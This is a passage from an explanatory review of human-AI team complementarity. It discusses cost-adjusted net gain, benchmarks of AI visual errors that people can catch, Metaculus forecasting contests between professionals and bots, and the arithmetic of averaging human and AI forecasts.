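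Their data do support the more general point that shared errors limit what a team can gain. They used a mathematical rule to combine the answers of 145 people and 20 AI models on pictures with 16 possible labels. Pairs below the estimated threshold gained about 4 percentage points over their better member, and pairs above it gained almost nothing. Because a rule combined the answers, the gains don't show what people would achieve by reading the AI's advice.

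Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, compares teams with the oracle ceiling instead of with their better member. He proves that a team can't beat this ceiling if it only picks one of its members' answers. A team can beat it when the answer is a quantity, because the members' estimates can be averaged. If the person expects customers to want 90 coats, the AI expects 110 and the true number is 100, their average is more accurate than either estimate.

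Ferrario suggests that researchers may need to rethink how they study complementarity if this stricter comparison is the right one for important decisions. That comparison seems too strict for deciding whether to use a team, because a hospital would welcome 84 right decisions instead of 80 even if 90 were possible.

### Counting the cost of a better team

Complementarity does not account for cost, and researchers can measure it only after the fact. Ferrario and colleagues therefore propose treating it as one piece of evidence about whether a team is reliable, alongside evidence about training, monitoring, fairness and how the team copes with updates.

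Their argument draws on *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results. A patient can't check a diagnosis but may reasonably accept it if the doctor and the AI have a good record together and the clinic keeps testing them. That record is stronger if it shows complementarity, meaning that the two have done better together than either would have alone.

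This answers the patient's question, but not that of a doctor who disagrees with the AI about the next scan.

To account for cost, Ferrario and colleagues define

net gain = gain − λ × cost.

The gain is the reduction in errors compared with the team's better member, and λ is the smallest improvement an institution would accept for each unit of cost. Suppose an AI alone makes 20 mistakes in 100 cases, while a doctor working with it makes 19 and spends ten minutes on each case. The team prevents one mistake in 1,000 minutes of the doctor's time. If the hospital wants at least one prevented mistake for every 600 minutes, the net gain is 1 − 1,000/600 ≈ −0.67 mistakes, so the arrangement isn't worth it. If the team prevented four mistakes in the same time, the net gain would be about 2.3.

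The answer depends on what would happen otherwise. If the AI would decide alone, all ten minutes are extra. If a doctor would spend ten minutes on each patient anyway, the AI's advice might add almost no time. The choice of λ is also a value judgement, and a hospital that wants to keep or scrap a system could choose a λ that supports that decision.

Ferrario and colleagues give the example of a forensic examiner who compares voice recordings with the help of software. The examiner and the software usually agree, so working together improves accuracy only slightly, but the examiner has to document every extra check for the court. The delays may do more harm than correcting an occasional mistake does good. Ferrario and colleagues also advise regulators not to require complementarity, because this would encourage institutions to aim to score better than the person or the AI alone while leaving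 unclear how reliable the whole process must be.

### Where people still catch mistakes

As AI improves, people may still be able to correct it if its remaining errors are easy for them to see. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and four closely related questions.

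Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is useful to know because a person can count a few mugs quickly. But an AI that is right about one picture may be wrong about a very similar one, so its errors are stochastic, like those the box-sorters found hard to learn. The researchers chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the results don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

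AI models do worse than people on some visual tasks and better on others, so "bad at pictures" would be too broad a rule for deciding when to override them. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models in July on tasks that require looking over a picture repeatedly, such as counting separate regions. Three people scored 96.1% on average, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. But on some visual questions in *FlowBench* (2026), published in November, a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did better than people. It did especially well at judging whether objects in a scene were within a certain distance of each other after something had moved (85.6%, compared with 71.3% for people).

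The people and models in *FlowBench* answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, people often answered as if nothing had moved. A person who overrode the AI on these questions because "AI is bad at pictures" would probably make the team's answers worse.

### When forecasters and AI are about equal

Forecasting shows how quickly the balance between people and AI can change. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero means they did equally well.

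| Season | Bots' score |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last difference is far too small to show which team was better. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, so some people may still be clearly better than the AI even though the teams are about equal. In a different contest, the Metaculus Cup, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

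Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, attributes the bots' success mainly to research. In half an hour, an AI can read what would take a person a week, including election results in Amharic. It still can't open some web pages, and it is sometimes too confident or misses connections that other forecasters would make. The best human forecasters already use AI for research, so contests between people and AI may partly compare AI alone with people using AI.

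None of these contests tested whether a professional who sees a bot's forecast can improve on it. When two forecasters are equally accurate, though, they can gain without knowing who is right. Suppose each gives a probability, and we measure the error as the square of its distance from the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Then

error of the average = average of the two errors − *d*² / 4,

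where *d*² is the average squared difference between the forecasts. If the two are equally accurate but don't always agree, their average is more accurate than either.

This advantage shrinks as the AI becomes more accurate relative to the person. Suppose the AI's error is 0.12, the person's is 0.13, and their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, so *d*² is 0.04. The average of their forecasts has an error of 0.115, which is lower than either's alone. If the AI's error falls to 0.10 and nothing else changes, the average has an error of 0.105, which is worse than the AI's alone. Giving the person one-eighth of the weight would still beat the AI, but only by about 0.0006.
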